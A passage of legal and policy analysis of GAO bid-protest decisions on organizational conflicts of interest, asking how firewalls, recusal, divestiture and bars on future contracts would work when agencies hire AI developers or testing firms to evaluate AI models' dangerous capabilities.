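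GAO has said that a firewall can be enough to resolve a conflict caused by unequal access to information. In *L-3 Services, Inc* (2009), a dispute over an Air Force communications contract, GAO stated that an effective mitigation plan may resolve a potential conflict of this type. An agency can also remove the advantage by giving all bidders the same information, but that would not work for secret test questions. If an agency published its cyberattack problems, developers could train their models on them and the test would lose much of its value. For AI evaluation, a firewall may therefore be the best available remedy for unequal access to information.

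### How GAO reasons about impaired objectivity

Impaired objectivity can do harm even if no information crosses the firewall. An evaluator who works for a developer knows which results would help the company without hearing from its sales department.

The leading decision is GAO's *Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc.* (1995). A military health office was buying managed care for California and Hawaii under a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped the office write the requirements and did much of the evaluation of bidders' costs. One bidder, QualMed, proposed to pay about $183 million for mental health care to a subcontractor that had the same parent company as Lewin-VHI. Lewin-VHI was therefore helping to judge a bid that would benefit its sister company.

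The parent's lawyer prepared a mitigation plan that barred contact between the subcontractor and the Lewin-VHI employees working on the procurement. Those employees' pay did not depend on whether the subcontractor got the work. The office's lawyer was satisfied, and the office chose QualMed, which its selecting officials considered essentially tied with another bidder.

GAO upheld the losing bidders' protests on 27 July 1995. It accepted that the firewall may have prevented leaks and pressure on the evaluators to favor QualMed, and that the evaluators may have had no direct financial interest in the result. But GAO called a firewall "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, because the problem was "an organizational, not an individual, conflict of interest". Lewin-VHI's corporate family would gain from an evaluation that favored QualMed, however well the plan insulated the individual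 evaluators.

GAO also did not require the protesters to prove that anyone had been biased. Once the facts establish a significant, unresolved conflict, GAO presumes that it does harm. GAO did not question the evaluators' honesty, but the agency could not rely on it. A clean record therefore does little to help a firm defend its firewall.

The Johnson Controls decision of 13 February 2001, the first of the two 2001 protests that Szeliga summarizes, involved both types of conflict in the same company. Innolog ran the database and also advised the Army on how efficiently its bases did maintenance and which bases should do which work. If its partner won the Fort Benning contract, Innolog could recommend sending more work there. The award's defenders cited a firewall in response to the database claim and argued that the Army could discount Innolog's advice or avoid asking for it. GAO decided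 the two issues separately and upheld the protest on both. It found "a fundamental conflict" between performing the services and evaluating their efficiency, which even a perfect firewall around the database would not have removed.

GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc* (2008) explains the point more fully. SRA designed changes to the Drug Enforcement Administration's main computer system, then won a second contract to run and maintain the agency's systems, which would require it to comment on its own designs. SRA offered to add a firewall if the agency thought one necessary, with financial as well as informational separation. SRA would manage the contracts through "separate organizations with separate interests", and staff on one contract could not work on the other without the contracting officer's written approval.

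On 30 December 2008, GAO found that the firewall would help little, if at all, because the employees on both contracts would still work for "the same organization with an incentive to benefit SRA overall". SRA would not have earned extra work by implementing its own designs, so its interest was less direct than the one created by the $183 million subcontract in Aetna. But GAO agreed with the protester that repeated criticism of SRA's designs could hurt the company's performance ratings and its chances in later competitions. By that reasoning, wanting to protect its standing with a customer could impair an AI evaluator's objectivity, even if no payment depends on the result.

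GAO's *Steel Point Solutions, LLC* (7 July 2021) concerned Deloitte's work for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Deloitte won a contract to recommend and supply software to automate the agency's business processes when it was already a subcontractor on a task order to help the agency decide which information technology to invest in. It could therefore advise the agency to buy products that Deloitte sold. The contracting officer noted that the prime contractor on the task order had a plan to put up a firewall if Deloitte ever faced a conflict. GAO called Deloitte's two roles a "textbook example" of a firm in a position to influence its own well-being, and it found no evidence that the firewall existed.

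The contracting officer in GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2025) did take precautions, but against a different conflict. A small company called CME supplied a contract specialist to the Federal Election Commission's procurement office, then competed to provide accounting support to the same office. The officer kept the specialist out of the competition, had all bids sent to her own email account, and made sure nobody put them on a shared drive. But the protester also worried that, after the award, CME could help the commission manage CME's own contract.

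GAO upheld the protest on 13 November 2025, observing that the officer's measures seemed to address unequal access to information rather than impaired objectivity. The commission also had no record from the time showing how the officer had analyzed the conflict. The officer's mistake is understandable, because keeping bids away from a bidder's employee is a sensible precaution and may make an official feel that the conflict is under control.

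GAO does not seem to be softening its approach. *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ward & Berry, counts three protests that GAO upheld over impaired objectivity in about six months of 2025. But the decisions do not establish that a firm with impaired objectivity can never do the work. In Aetna, GAO rejected an automatic ban, although it concluded that no plan could have mitigated that particular conflict, given the value of the subcontract, Lewin-VHI's large role, and how subjective the cost evaluation was. In Nortel, Steel Point and Castro, GAO mainly faulted the agency's analysis and told it to reconsider the conflict. In Castro, GAO expressly left open both mitigation and a waiver.

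### Could a stronger barrier weaken the shared interest?

GAO's position is a legal presumption, and there is a reasonable argument against it. A firm has no judgment apart from that of its employees. If the evaluators earn nothing extra from a favorable finding, hear nothing from the sales staff, and report to a manager who has no stake either, it isn't obvious how the firm's interest would affect their work. GAO's decisions also provide no evidence about how often evaluators behind a firewall skew their findings, since GAO does not need to find actual bias.

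The firm's interest could still influence evaluators behind a firewall. The firm hires them, sets their team's budget and decides whether the team continues to exist. Evaluators may own company shares or hope for a better job elsewhere in the company. They may also want their employer to do well, which could affect their work without their noticing. The protester in Nortel suggested that SRA might "subconsciously pull its punches". A contracting officer can check who has a key to an office, but can't readily check whether a tester gave up on a difficult attack a day early out of loyalty. This difficulty seems to me the best defense of GAO's presumption.

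Paying evaluators separately addresses only part of the conflict of interest. It can remove a bonus for a convenient result, but an evaluator who holds shares in a developer still gains when the whole company does well, and the company still controls the team's budget and future. GAO considered arrangements with some financial separation in both Aetna and Nortel and was not persuaded by either.

Separate boards would probably not have saved the award in Aetna, because GAO said that it saw no legal basis for distinguishing between affiliates in such a case. GAO did find that the affiliates' leadership overlapped. Three of the four directors of Lewin-VHI and its sister company were the same people, and the two companies had the same corporate secretary. Lewin-VHI had also given the executive who led its work for the health office a goal of marketing a product with another company in the group.

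GAO considered a more independent affiliate in *Solutions71, LLC* (2025). The Air Force hired DDC IT Services for about $18 million to maintain a mapping system. A sister company, Diné Source, already had a contract to test the system's code and recommend improvements. Each company had its own leadership and operated autonomously, though their parent provided some shared services.

On 30 December 2025, GAO denied the claim of unequal access to information but upheld the claim of impaired objectivity. Diné Source's employees might have learned something useful about the coming contract, but there was no evidence that they had shared it with the team writing DDC IT's bid, and DDC IT stated that the two groups had had no contact. That separation was not enough to defeat the objectivity claim, which GAO upheld because the Air Force had not properly considered whether Diné Source could give unbiased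 advice about its sister company's work. GAO did not say that the conflict was incurable.

Some weaker ties may not create a conflict. In the L-3 case, a company that supplied advisers to the Air Force's evaluation team had previously employed a member of the winning team as a subcontractor. GAO looked for a direct financial benefit from a favorable evaluation and found the link too remote. By that reasoning, an evaluator that once did a joint project with an AI developer might not need a firewall, while one that receives regular fees from the developer would have a conflict that a firewall could not cure.

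GAO has also denied a protest and allowed the Department of Housing and Urban Development to accept a mitigation plan for impaired objectivity. In that procurement, only one subcontractor had a potential conflict, and it could affect only a small part of the work. The decision does little to help a developer that wants to run a whole dangerous-capability test, because the developer's conflict would affect nearly every task.

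A firewall around the conflicted part of the work can also fail. The federal Medicare agency hired Cogent People to check data from the government's health insurance exchange, which Cogent's subcontractor helped to operate. Cogent promised to keep the subcontractor's staff from checking data the subcontractor had produced. According to Mondaq's *Agency Said Awardee Fully Mitigated OCI GAO Says Nope*, GAO did not accept the agency's view that this fully mitigated the conflict. In an Air Force case involving Leidos, GAO upheld the bidder's exclusion even though the proposed firewall came with a promise of recusal.

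A remark in Steel Point suggests that a firewall may sometimes matter. GAO said it was more concerned because there was no evidence the firewall had been put in place, which would be odd if firewalls were always irrelevant. The prime contractor, a separate company from Deloitte, was supposed to create that firewall. An outside company might be able to keep Deloitte away from particular decisions, which a barrier between two Deloitte teams could not do. But GAO did not explain the remark, and an official should not rely on it.

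The January 2025 proposal takes a middle position. According to the Federal Register notice, barriers and internal controls may reduce the risk that an affiliate's interests will influence a contractor's judgment. An agency could use them to keep executives with a direct interest in the affiliate's performance from taking part in the work. But a firewall that only limits information sharing may not be enough. Where impaired objectivity could pose a significant risk to the agency, the contracting officer should not accept a firewall as the only mitigation.

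The proposal also lists questions an officer could ask about two affiliates when deciding whether to lift a ban on future contracts. They cover the affiliates' financial relationship, corporate control, barriers to sharing information, any overlap in their work, and existing controls. According to the proposal, barriers take a lot of resources but may be worthwhile if they let an affiliate compete in a narrow industry. This reasoning is about competition for later contracts, so it does not show that a shortage of firms makes a firewall better at protecting objectivity.

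This middle position is more plausible than treating every barrier as useless. A team is probably less exposed to pressure if executives cannot see its drafts, change its budget midway or dismiss its leader. But these protections only reduce the influence of a shared interest, and we do not know by how much. Under the current rules, an officer who relied on a firewall alone would have a weak defense in a protest. When few firms are in the market, there may be nobody able to protest, and the officer would then have to apply GAO's reasoning without a protest to enforce it.

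### Firewalls that existed only on paper

Even for unequal access to information, a firewall works only if it is in place before anyone learns the information. In the L-3 case, one division of SI International helped the Air Force plan a large communications contract in the first half of 2005, and another division later joined a team bidding for it. The company sent the Air Force unsigned, undated mitigation plans for the two divisions in July and August 2005, after the planning work had ended.

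The contracting officer then asked basic questions about the plan for the bidding division: how the company's computers would isolate sensitive information, how the government could check compliance, and how employees would be kept apart when the two divisions no longer had separate premises. The Air Force did not have a signed plan until August 2006. The one employee who did the planning work had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but it did not bind either division. GAO described the plan the Air Force relied on as "self-executing", since the Air Force had not seen, evaluated or monitored it during the work.

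The firewall in Johnson Controls failed more visibly. While the partners were considering a bid at another base, Fort Knox, Innolog's business development manager suggested that a colleague from the bidding team talk to Innolog's analyst there about staffing. The manager of the database contract helped arrange a meeting and canceled it only after the analyst worried that it might be improper. For Fort Benning, Innolog sent its business development manager on a site visit with a senior analyst who had access to the relevant data. GAO asked for proof of a firewall but received no nondisclosure statement for that analyst. The business development manager testified that he had never heard the term "mitigation plan".

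In Aetna, the plan that the parent company gave the agency in 1994 left out the dollar value of the subcontract and the fact that the two companies shared directors. It also wrongly said that they had no officers in common. The office's lawyer approved the plan without checking it, and GAO called it unreasonable to let the firm with the conflict decide how to describe and resolve that conflict.

In 1992 the same office told Lewin-VHI that no plan could resolve an earlier and much smaller conflict, then approved one about five weeks later. GAO thought that the office's need for the firm's help was a significant factor in the approval. Under the plan, Lewin-VHI would evaluate bids without knowing who had submitted them, where feasible, and officials would closely scrutinize its work. GAO found that no part of the affected bid had been evaluated blind, and saw no evidence of close scrutiny.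 This precedent is discouraging for a market with few evaluators, because an agency that thinks it can't do without one has a reason to accept a weak plan and little desire to find out later that the evaluator has broken it.

An officer can guard against some of these failures by getting a signed plan before work starts, checking its factual claims against other sources, and inspecting the firewall during the contract. The Federal Register proposal would make the plan part of the contract and preserve the government's right to review how the firm carries it out. A bidder relying on an existing firewall would also have to state that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody breached it during bid preparation, or explain any breach.

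### A developer that walls off its evaluation team

Suppose an agency wants to hire an AI developer to test whether a rival's unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer offers a separate evaluation team with its own office, computing accounts, managers and pay scheme.

The agency should insist on most of this whatever it decides about objectivity. The rival is unlikely to hand over its model if the evaluators can discuss its weaknesses with people building a competing product. Anyone who trains the developer's own models also must not see the government's secret test problems. The barrier would need to cover conversations between employees, shared code, computing logs and any internal AI assistant that can search both teams' files.

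A firewall does not change what the developer stands to gain or lose from the result. Everyone on the evaluation team would know the stakes, and many might own shares in the company. Moving the team into a subsidiary that the developer still owned would not help much, given GAO's treatment of affiliates in Aetna and Solutions71. The shared interest would be even more direct if the team were testing the developer's own model.

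A strict firewall could also cut the evaluators off from much of the technical skill that is the reason for hiring a developer, because that skill belongs to the people who build and train its models. Evaluators who ask those colleagues for help may reveal what they have learned about the rival's model, but without that help their skills may fall behind as methods change. The agency could end up with a team that lacks some of the developer's technical advantage and still has its conflict of interest.

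The same limits apply to a commercial testing company that serves both the government and developers. A firewall can keep secret test questions from the developers, but the company still depends on them for income. A small nonprofit that needs developers' permission to test their models may have no independent staff to separate, because the whole organization depends on that access.

The contracting officer should therefore record each conflict separately, along with the measure meant to address it. For the developer in this example, a firewall would be a good measure for unequal access to information, but the officer would need to record a different one for impaired objectivity.

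## Recusal and giving the conflicted work to another firm

A firewall leaves the conflicted firm doing the work. A contracting officer can instead recuse the firm from tasks that involve its own interests and give them to someone else. GAO has been much more willing to accept this than a firewall alone. According to GAO's *Leidos, Inc* (2019), the cases in which a firewall has helped with impaired objectivity involved moving work to a separate entity.

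A workable plan starts with a list of the tasks that could affect the firm's other interests. For a testing company that advises one AI developer, the list would include testing that developer's models and probably writing the questions used to score them. The plan then removes the firm from those tasks, including any review of the results, and names a replacement, such as a subcontractor, another team member or government staff. Someone also has to check each new assignment against the list.

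If nobody takes over the recused firm's work, the agency gets no results for the models where the conflict was worst. If the replacement takes direction from the conflicted firm, its results may still be biased.

### The EITaaS decision

The Leidos decision (B-417994, 17 December 2019) concerned the company's bid to continue the Air Force's Common Computing Environment, a program that moves the service's software to the commercial cloud and supports it there. The bid was worth $728 million, according to Washington Technology's *Leidos' $728M Air Force cloud bid nixed by subcontractor OCI* (2019).

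Leidos planned to use a subcontractor that had worked on the cloud program for years, called Subcontractor A in the public version of the decision. Subcontractor A also advised the Air Force on Enterprise IT as a Service (EITaaS), an experiment in buying IT from commercial suppliers at a few of the roughly 200 Air Force bases. The Air Force intended the experiment to shape its whole IT strategy, including how much software would move to the cloud and under which contract. It worried that Subcontractor A would steer work toward the cloud program, which paid partly by the hour.

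Subcontractor A offered a firewall and recusal. Its EITaaS staff signed nondisclosure agreements and could not work on the cloud bid, although one senior vice president and a marketing team supported both programs. If the Air Force asked for EITaaS advice that involved the cloud program, the company would recuse itself. Leidos added that the prime contractor on the advisory work could then use a different subcontractor.

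The Air Force did not think this would work. It needed Subcontractor A, a key adviser, in every part of EITaaS. As a subcontractor, the company could not withdraw from tasks on its own authority, and it was unclear who would replace it. The Air Force also thought the work could not be divided, because an adviser who had to ignore the cloud program could not give useful advice on the wider strategy.

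Leidos replied that the two programs were separate and that Subcontractor A had not yet needed to recuse itself. GAO thought this addressed whether a conflict would arise, not whether recusal would cure one. Leidos also noted that Subcontractor A had repeatedly asked the Air Force for comments on its plan, but GAO held that the companies, not the agency, were responsible for proposing an adequate plan.

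GAO decided only that the Air Force had been reasonable, so the case does not show that recusal must fail. GAO can accept a plan even when the replacement is unnamed, as it did in Calspan Corp. (1995), where a "to-be-named" subcontractor or government staff would take over some tasks. Subcontractor A's plan also had other weaknesses. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Impaired Objectivity and the Ability to Influence* (2020), advises contractors to make sure they have the authority to recuse themselves before offering to, and to identify who would do the work.

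Before award, an officer hiring an AI evaluator can ask for the prime contractor's written consent and a signed commitment from the replacement firm. The officer will find it harder to tell whether the work can be divided.

### Replacement firms that GAO accepted

GAO dealt with that problem in three 2006 decisions on protests by Alion, an engineering company. Alion and its predecessors had advised a military center on the use of radio frequencies for more than 40 years when the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) gave the work to ITT in 2005. ITT made radios, radar and jamming equipment, so its advice could affect its own sales. ITT proposed to pass the conflicted tasks to subcontractors behind a firewall, and DISA estimated that these tasks would make up at most 15 percent of the work.

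In *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (9 January 2006), GAO upheld Alion's protest because DISA had not properly examined the interests of ITT, its competitors and its customers. DISA had found no conflict in the task area that covered investigating radio interference, although ITT had recognized in its own plan that analyzing an ITT product would create one.

On the same day, GAO's companion decision *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006) upheld a protest over a separate $33.8 million order for advice on spectrum policy. In a three-page assessment, DISA had estimated that 7.3 percent of the work was conflicted. ITT was to recommend policies, assess new technologies and represent the Defense Department at outside meetings, where its staff would have to answer questions on the spot and might have to argue the department's case to other ITT employees. GAO thought it unrealistic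 to expect anyone to identify the conflicted tasks in advance and split them off, because the parts of the work were so closely connected.

DISA then redid its analysis of the engineering contract. It studied ITT's products, competitors and customers, using securities filings, trade journals and its own engineers' knowledge. It also reviewed every project completed under Alion's contract in the previous fiscal year, decided which ones would have created a conflict for ITT, and added up their costs. The conflicted share came to 29 percent, which DISA raised to 32 percent after Alion challenged some of its judgments.

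This time GAO denied the protest, in *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (26 September 2006). GAO did not expect the forecast to be exact. DISA would issue separate task orders for conflicted work, and it had identified which subcontractors could handle that work in each area. DISA concluded that using them would have little effect on cost, timeliness or quality. Alion objected that DISA could not trust ITT to report its own conflicts. GAO answered that DISA would review each order independently and was required to do so.

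When only a subcontractor has the conflict, GAO has let the prime contractor do this checking. In Epoch Engineering (1997), the prime contractor analyzed noise from ships and submarines and kept conflicted tasks away from a subcontractor that built such vessels.

In GAO's *Business Consulting Associates, LLC* (2007), the housing department accepted the winning bidder's mitigation plan, which also moved work from a subcontractor to the prime contractor. The subcontractor, Reznick, had done accounting and underwriting for some of the properties whose loans the contract covered. The prime contractor would handle those properties itself, and the department found that the company had the skill to do so without Reznick's help. The protester wanted the work to go to a firm outside the team. GAO saw no need for that, because the two companies were separate and teaming up did not by itself give the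 prime contractor Reznick's interest.

In GAO's *Deutsche Bank* (2001), the prime contractor had the conflict. A subcontractor took over loans on the properties that the prime contractor had previously handled for the housing department, and it reported on those loans directly to the department.

GAO accepted a plan in which nearly a third of the work was conflicted and rejected one based on an estimate of 7.3 percent, so the share of work affected does not explain these results by itself. The smaller estimate had very little analysis behind it, but the policy work was also much harder to divide. Unlike loans and engineering projects, strategic advice of the kind at issue in Leidos usually doesn't come in separate units, which would let an officer see what a firm should not work on.

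The decisions give less attention to the prime contractor's control over its subcontractors. Direct reporting in Deutsche Bank removed one way for the prime contractor to influence the findings. In the September Alion decision, GAO relied on DISA's review of task orders and did not discuss whether subcontractors might favor ITT's products to win more work from it. This is a weakness in the precedent because the prime contractor still pays the subcontractor when a firewall separates them.

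The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register treats handing work to an unconflicted team member as useful only if controls ensure that the conflicted firm has "no input or influence" on how the other firm does it. This condition is hard to meet in an ordinary subcontract, because the prime contractor chooses the subcontractor, reviews its drafts and decides whether to hire it again. To come close, an agency would probably have to approve the subcontractor, receive its findings unedited, and stop the prime contractor from cutting the subcontractor's budget or dismissing it without permission.

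### How much AI testing would be left

The Commerce Department's testing center has announced agreements with five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If an agency wanted to test one model from each and compare every pair, it would need five tests and ten comparisons. If Anthropic won the contract and recused itself only from work on its own model, it would keep four of the tests and six of the comparisons.

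But the other four models compete with Anthropic's. In the January decision on the engineering contract, GAO found that ITT assessing a competitor's products would create a conflict similar to assessing its own. GAO applied the principle again in C2C Innovative Solutions (2018), reproduced in Wifcon's *FAR 9.500*, a collection of protest decisions. The protester argued that a Medicare contractor's subsidiary could draw attention to competitors' mistakes and keep quiet about its parent's. GAO upheld the protest because the agency had not properly examined the conflict. If Anthropic also has to recuse itself from testing its competitors' models, it has none left to test.

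The table shows what remains for different evaluators, assuming that each test is a separate task.

| Evaluator | Tests left, out of 5 | Comparisons left, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, recused only from its own model | 4 | 6 |
| Developer, recused from competitors' models too | 0 | 0 |
| Testing company with one developer client | 4 | 6 |
| Testing company with two developer clients | 3 | 3 |
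| Testing company with three developer clients | 2 | 1 |
| Nonprofit that depends on all five developers for access | 0 | 0 |

Recusal eliminates comparisons faster than single-model tests because a conflict over either model rules out comparing the two. The last row is the strictest reading. An officer might reasonably decide that needing a developer's goodwill for access is a weaker interest than earning fees from it, and look for a safeguard other than recusal.

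An agency could also hire two developers and have each test the other's model. This would keep developers from testing their own models, but every test would still come from a competitor. The officer might find that acceptable for a particular test, since section 9.505-3 lets a firm evaluate a competitor's offer with proper safeguards. The agency would then be relying on those safeguards, because recusal would not address the conflict over a competitor's model.

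Recusal is much more useful with testing companies that have only one or two developer clients, especially if the agency hires more than one company. If one works for OpenAI and the other for xAI, each can test models from the other's client. This fails for any developer that is a client of both, so an officer choosing evaluators should check that each developer has at least one evaluator with no ties to it. That could become harder if the developers all hire safety auditors from the same small pool.

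Some of the work can't be divided by model, because the agency will probably want the same questions, scoring rules and danger thresholds for all five. A company that advises OpenAI could step aside from testing OpenAI's model and still write questions that the model handles well. This shared design work looks more like the policy advice in the companion Alion decision than like separate engineering projects. The agency should do it in-house or give it to someone without a developer client. The conflicted company could then run tests that others have designed.

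Dividing the tests also makes the results harder to compare. If one evaluator works harder than another to draw out a model's best performance, a low score may be due more to the evaluator's lack of effort than to the model's lack of ability. The agency can check for this by having both evaluators test a model on which neither has a conflict.

### Whether the replacement would be independent

A few evaluators could probably replace a conflicted firm on a particular model, though they may not be available when the agency needs them. The law blog Inside Government Contracts describes subcontracting the problematic work as a common way to reduce conflicts, but warns that subcontractors may have conflicts of their own. An officer should therefore ask the replacement firm the same questions about clients, ownership and access as the original firm.

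Suppose Anthropic is the prime contractor and hires a small testing company to evaluate its own model. Anthropic would decide which version the tester saw, how many of the safeguards to switch off, how many queries to allow and when access ended. If the tester also used Anthropic's testing software or asked its engineers how to get the best performance from the model, Anthropic would have even more influence over the result. The two companies could have separate staff and still fall well short of the proposed "no input or influence" condition.

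No arrangement could meet that condition literally for an unreleased model, because any evaluator has to get the model from its developer. But the agency can remove much of the evaluator's dependence on the developer by negotiating access itself, settling the model version and the limits on use before testing begins, and paying for the computing. Instead of the developer's testing software, the evaluator can use a free alternative such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute released in 2024. The subcontractor can also report directly to the government, as in Deutsche Bank.

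If the replacement can work this independently, the agency should ask whether it needs the prime contractor. Keeping ITT made sense because it could still do about two-thirds of the engineering work. A developer that has recused itself from all the testing would contribute little beyond managing the contract. Hiring the replacement directly would usually be better, and would also end the developer's control over the replacement's pay. A subcontract makes more sense when only a small part of the work is conflicted, or when the replacement is too small to manage a federal contract alone.

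The list of conflicted tasks will also change during the contract as evaluators gain and lose clients. Under the Federal Register proposal, a contractor would have to disclose a new conflict within five days of identifying it, and propose an update to its mitigation plan within 30 days of changing a subcontractor. These requirements would help the agency reassign work when an evaluator signs a new client. They would help less with an evaluator that has no developer clients yet but hopes to win some, because it can't recuse itself from testing every developer that might hire it later.

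## Divestiture and limits on future business

Divestiture, the sale of one of the two conflicting businesses, removes the interest that creates the conflict, while recusal and firewalls leave it in place. If an AI developer sells its evaluation team to a buyer with no stake in AI models, the evaluators' employer no longer gains when the developer does well. A testing company could also sell the business that advises developers and keep its government work.

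Subpart 9.5 sets no conditions for a divestiture, so the contracting officer has to work out which ties could survive one. Until the sale closes, the developer still owns the evaluation company and can call off the deal. After the sale, a developer that keeps a fifth of the company may still influence it, and evaluators who keep their stock in the developer still profit from a favorable finding. An earn-out, in which the buyer pays the seller more if the business later meets certain targets, gives the developer a reason to steer work to the evaluation company and sometimes a say in how the buyer runs the company.

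Supply contracts can also compromise an evaluator's independence after a divestiture. If it still rents computing or testing software from its former parent, it has to worry about losing access after a harsh report. The divestiture should therefore include the staff and tools the evaluator needs to run the test on its own.

### Defense companies that separated their advisers

Several American defense contractors once made military systems and also advised the government on what to buy. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 required the Defense Department to tighten its rules on such conflicts of interest. The rules generally barred a company that gave engineering advice on a major weapons program, and its affiliates, from helping to build the weapon. Congress allowed limited exceptions so that the department would not lose access to highly qualified advisers, an early version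 of the argument that thin markets justify exceptions.

On 8 November 2009, Northrop Grumman agreed to sell TASC, an advisory business with about 5,000 employees, for $1.65 billion in cash to investors led by General Atlantic and affiliates of Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. The company said it was selling because it wanted to "align quickly with the government's new organizational conflict of interest standards" (Northrop Grumman, 2009). The deal closed in December, after more than a year of preparation. According to Calvin Biesecker, a defense reporter, the company had gathered all its advisory work into one unit at the start of 2009 with a possible sale in mind.

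In early 2010, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) first turned a 500-person unit that served the Missile Defense Agency into an affiliate with its own managers and an outside board. By August it had decided to sell the unit because the department's draft rules also covered affiliates. In Washington Technology's *CSC sells unit to satisfy new ethics rule* (2010), the company's deputy general counsel asked why a structure that was good enough for foreign-owned contractors was not good enough for an American one. One answer is that the foreign-ownership structure mainly protects secrets and limits the owner's control, but employees still know who owns their company.

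L-3 Communications spun off Engility, a services business, on 17 July 2012 by giving its shareholders one Engility share for every six L-3 shares they held. L-3 received about $325 million in net proceeds, according to L-3 Communications' *L-3 Successfully Completes Spin-Off of Engility Holdings, Inc* (2012). L-3's chief executive said in Washington Technology's *L-3 board OKs share distribution of spinoff Engility* (2012) that Engility could now seek business "unconstrained by organizational conflict of interest regulations". Defense Daily reported that L-3 also made the spin-off because the market had changed and some of its labor-heavy businesses no longer fitted the rest of the company.

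Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) announced in August 2012 that it would split into two companies. Its chief executive, John Jumper, told investors and customers to expect more business for both "as we eliminate the burden of organizational conflicts of interest" (Government Executive, 2012). SAIC completed the split on 27 September 2013. Geo Week News' *SAIC splits in two* (2013) put the sizes at $6 billion for Leidos, which sold engineering, health and national security work, and $4 billion for the services company that kept the SAIC name.

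A spin-off is at first a weaker remedy than a sale to an outside buyer, because the same shareholders own both companies. If the stock is widely traded, the two groups of owners soon overlap less. But if an AI developer with a few dominant investors spun off its evaluators, those investors might control both companies for years.

After TASC became independent, its expected annual revenue fell from about $1.6 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2014, and it lost about a fifth of its staff. Engility agreed to buy it in October 2014 for $1.1 billion, roughly $550 million less than the investors had paid, and completed the purchase in February 2015. Washington Technology's *Engility makes $1.1B deal for TASC* (2014) attributed the lower price to a tough market, so independence was probably not the only cause.

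SAIC then bought Engility in a deal that closed on 14 January 2019. In SAIC's *Acquisition of Engility Holdings Inc by Science Applications International Corp Call* (2018), executives valued the deal at about $2.5 billion, including $900 million of debt, and described the result as a large, purely services company. The advisers whom Northrop Grumman and L-3 had separated now worked for one company, which had some products to sell. SAIC was delivering amphibious vehicles to the Marine Corps when the deal was announced. It had also competed to supply the Army's light tank and lost, and then began to rethink its vehicle business, according to Defense One's *SAIC Closes Engility Acquisition — and Looks for More Growth* (2019). If any former Engility staff were advising the Marine Corps on vehicles, the purchase gave them an interest they had not had before.

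These cases show that large companies will give up advisory businesses when conflict rules threaten enough revenue. They are poor evidence that the advice became more impartial, since the stated reasons come from executives explaining a transaction to investors. A split also doesn't protect a company from conflicts involving other members of its team. Six years after separating from SAIC, Leidos lost its Air Force cloud bid because of a subcontractor's advisory work.

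### Sales promised but not completed

A firm that wants a contract may offer to sell the conflicting business later. GAO considered such an offer in two decisions of 25 January 2010, *C2C Solutions, Inc* and *Cahaba Safeguard Administrators, LLC*. The federal Medicare agency had picked AdvanceMed, a CSC subsidiary, to look for fraud and waste in two regions. CSC also worked for insurers in Medicare's drug program, so AdvanceMed might have to audit its own parent.

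AdvanceMed first offered to put five independent directors in charge of the subsidiary. The contracting officer rejected this because the employees would still know they were evaluating their parent, CSC, and would still work toward its financial goals. On 30 September 2009 the officer told AdvanceMed that it had the best bid but could not have the contract. In a one-sentence reply the same day, CSC offered to sell AdvanceMed, end its contracts with the insurers, or subcontract the conflicted functions, "at its discretion", if the agency ever ordered work on the drug program. The officer accepted that day.

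GAO upheld both protests. CSC had not explained how or when it would carry out any of the options, and the agency had not analyzed whether they were feasible. Because CSC could choose among them, each one had to work. GAO doubted that subcontracting would, because AdvanceMed might still have to audit work CSC had already done, and CSC would remain responsible for its subcontractors' work. The agency also argued that the conflicted work was still in the future and that it could terminate the contract if necessary. GAO rejected both arguments, partly because this solicitation prohibited an award to any firm with an unresolved conflict.

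GAO did not rule out that a promised sale could be enough. In *C2C Solutions, Inc.; TrustSolutions, LLC* (June 2010), it let the agency give AdvanceMed another chance to improve its plan. CSC sold AdvanceMed to another contractor, NCI, for $62 million in 2011, according to Washington Technology's *CSC buys one health care provider, sells another* (2011).

An agency does not have to plan around a sale that may never happen. In 2011 the parent of Highmark Medicare Services, which processed Medicare claims in Pennsylvania, announced that it would buy a group of Pennsylvania hospitals. Highmark would then be processing claims from its parent's hospitals. The parent began looking for a buyer for Highmark, but did not reach an agreement until a month after Highmark had won a large Medicare contract in other states. The losing bidder said the agency should have considered how a sale would affect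 Highmark's costs and performance. GAO disagreed in *TrailBlazer Health Enterprises, LLC* (2012) because a sale was only a possibility at the time of award.

That ruling leaves a practical problem for AI evaluation. Highmark's bid had relied on services from its parent. A developer's evaluation team might likewise win a contract because of its parent's computing and engineers, then lose both in a sale meant to remove the conflict. An officer relying on a divestiture should therefore ask for a bid that describes the evaluator as it will be after the sale. The safest course is to require the sale to be completed before award. If the agency can't wait, it could require a signed agreement, a named buyer and a deadline before award, then hold back the conflicted tasks until the sale closes.

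### Bars on future contracts

A milder measure than divestiture is to restrict the firm's future work. Under section 9.507-2, an agency can make an award conditional on the contractor accepting such a restriction. The solicitation must state what the restriction covers and how long it lasts. The restriction must be reasonable in length and end on a specific date or when an identifiable event occurs, such as the award of the first production contract based on the contractor's specifications.

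Limits on future business work well against biased ground rules, because a firm that cannot bid on the follow-on contract has little reason to slant the specification. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would also use such limits where the hope of future work could impair a contractor's judgment on its present contract. That would help with an evaluator that has no developer clients yet but wants some, a case that recusal does not cover.

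A bar on federal contracts matters only to a firm that wants them. Engility's managers cared a great deal about losing government work because they had few other customers. An AI developer, however, earns most of its money from businesses and consumers, and a commercial testing company may earn most of its from developers. Barring either from the next federal contract does not affect the private income that creates the conflict.

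Section 9.507-2 also allows "some other restraint", so an agency could ask the evaluator to turn down private work from the developers it tests. The subpart's licensing example includes a similar restraint, which bars Contractor X from consulting for applicants. Whether an evaluator would agree depends on the price. Suppose a testing company earns $4 million a year from a developer, and an agency offers $2 million to test that developer's model if the company takes no money from the developer for two years. The company would give up $8 million in revenue to gain $2 million. It would probably refuse unless the agency paid much more or offered several years of work.

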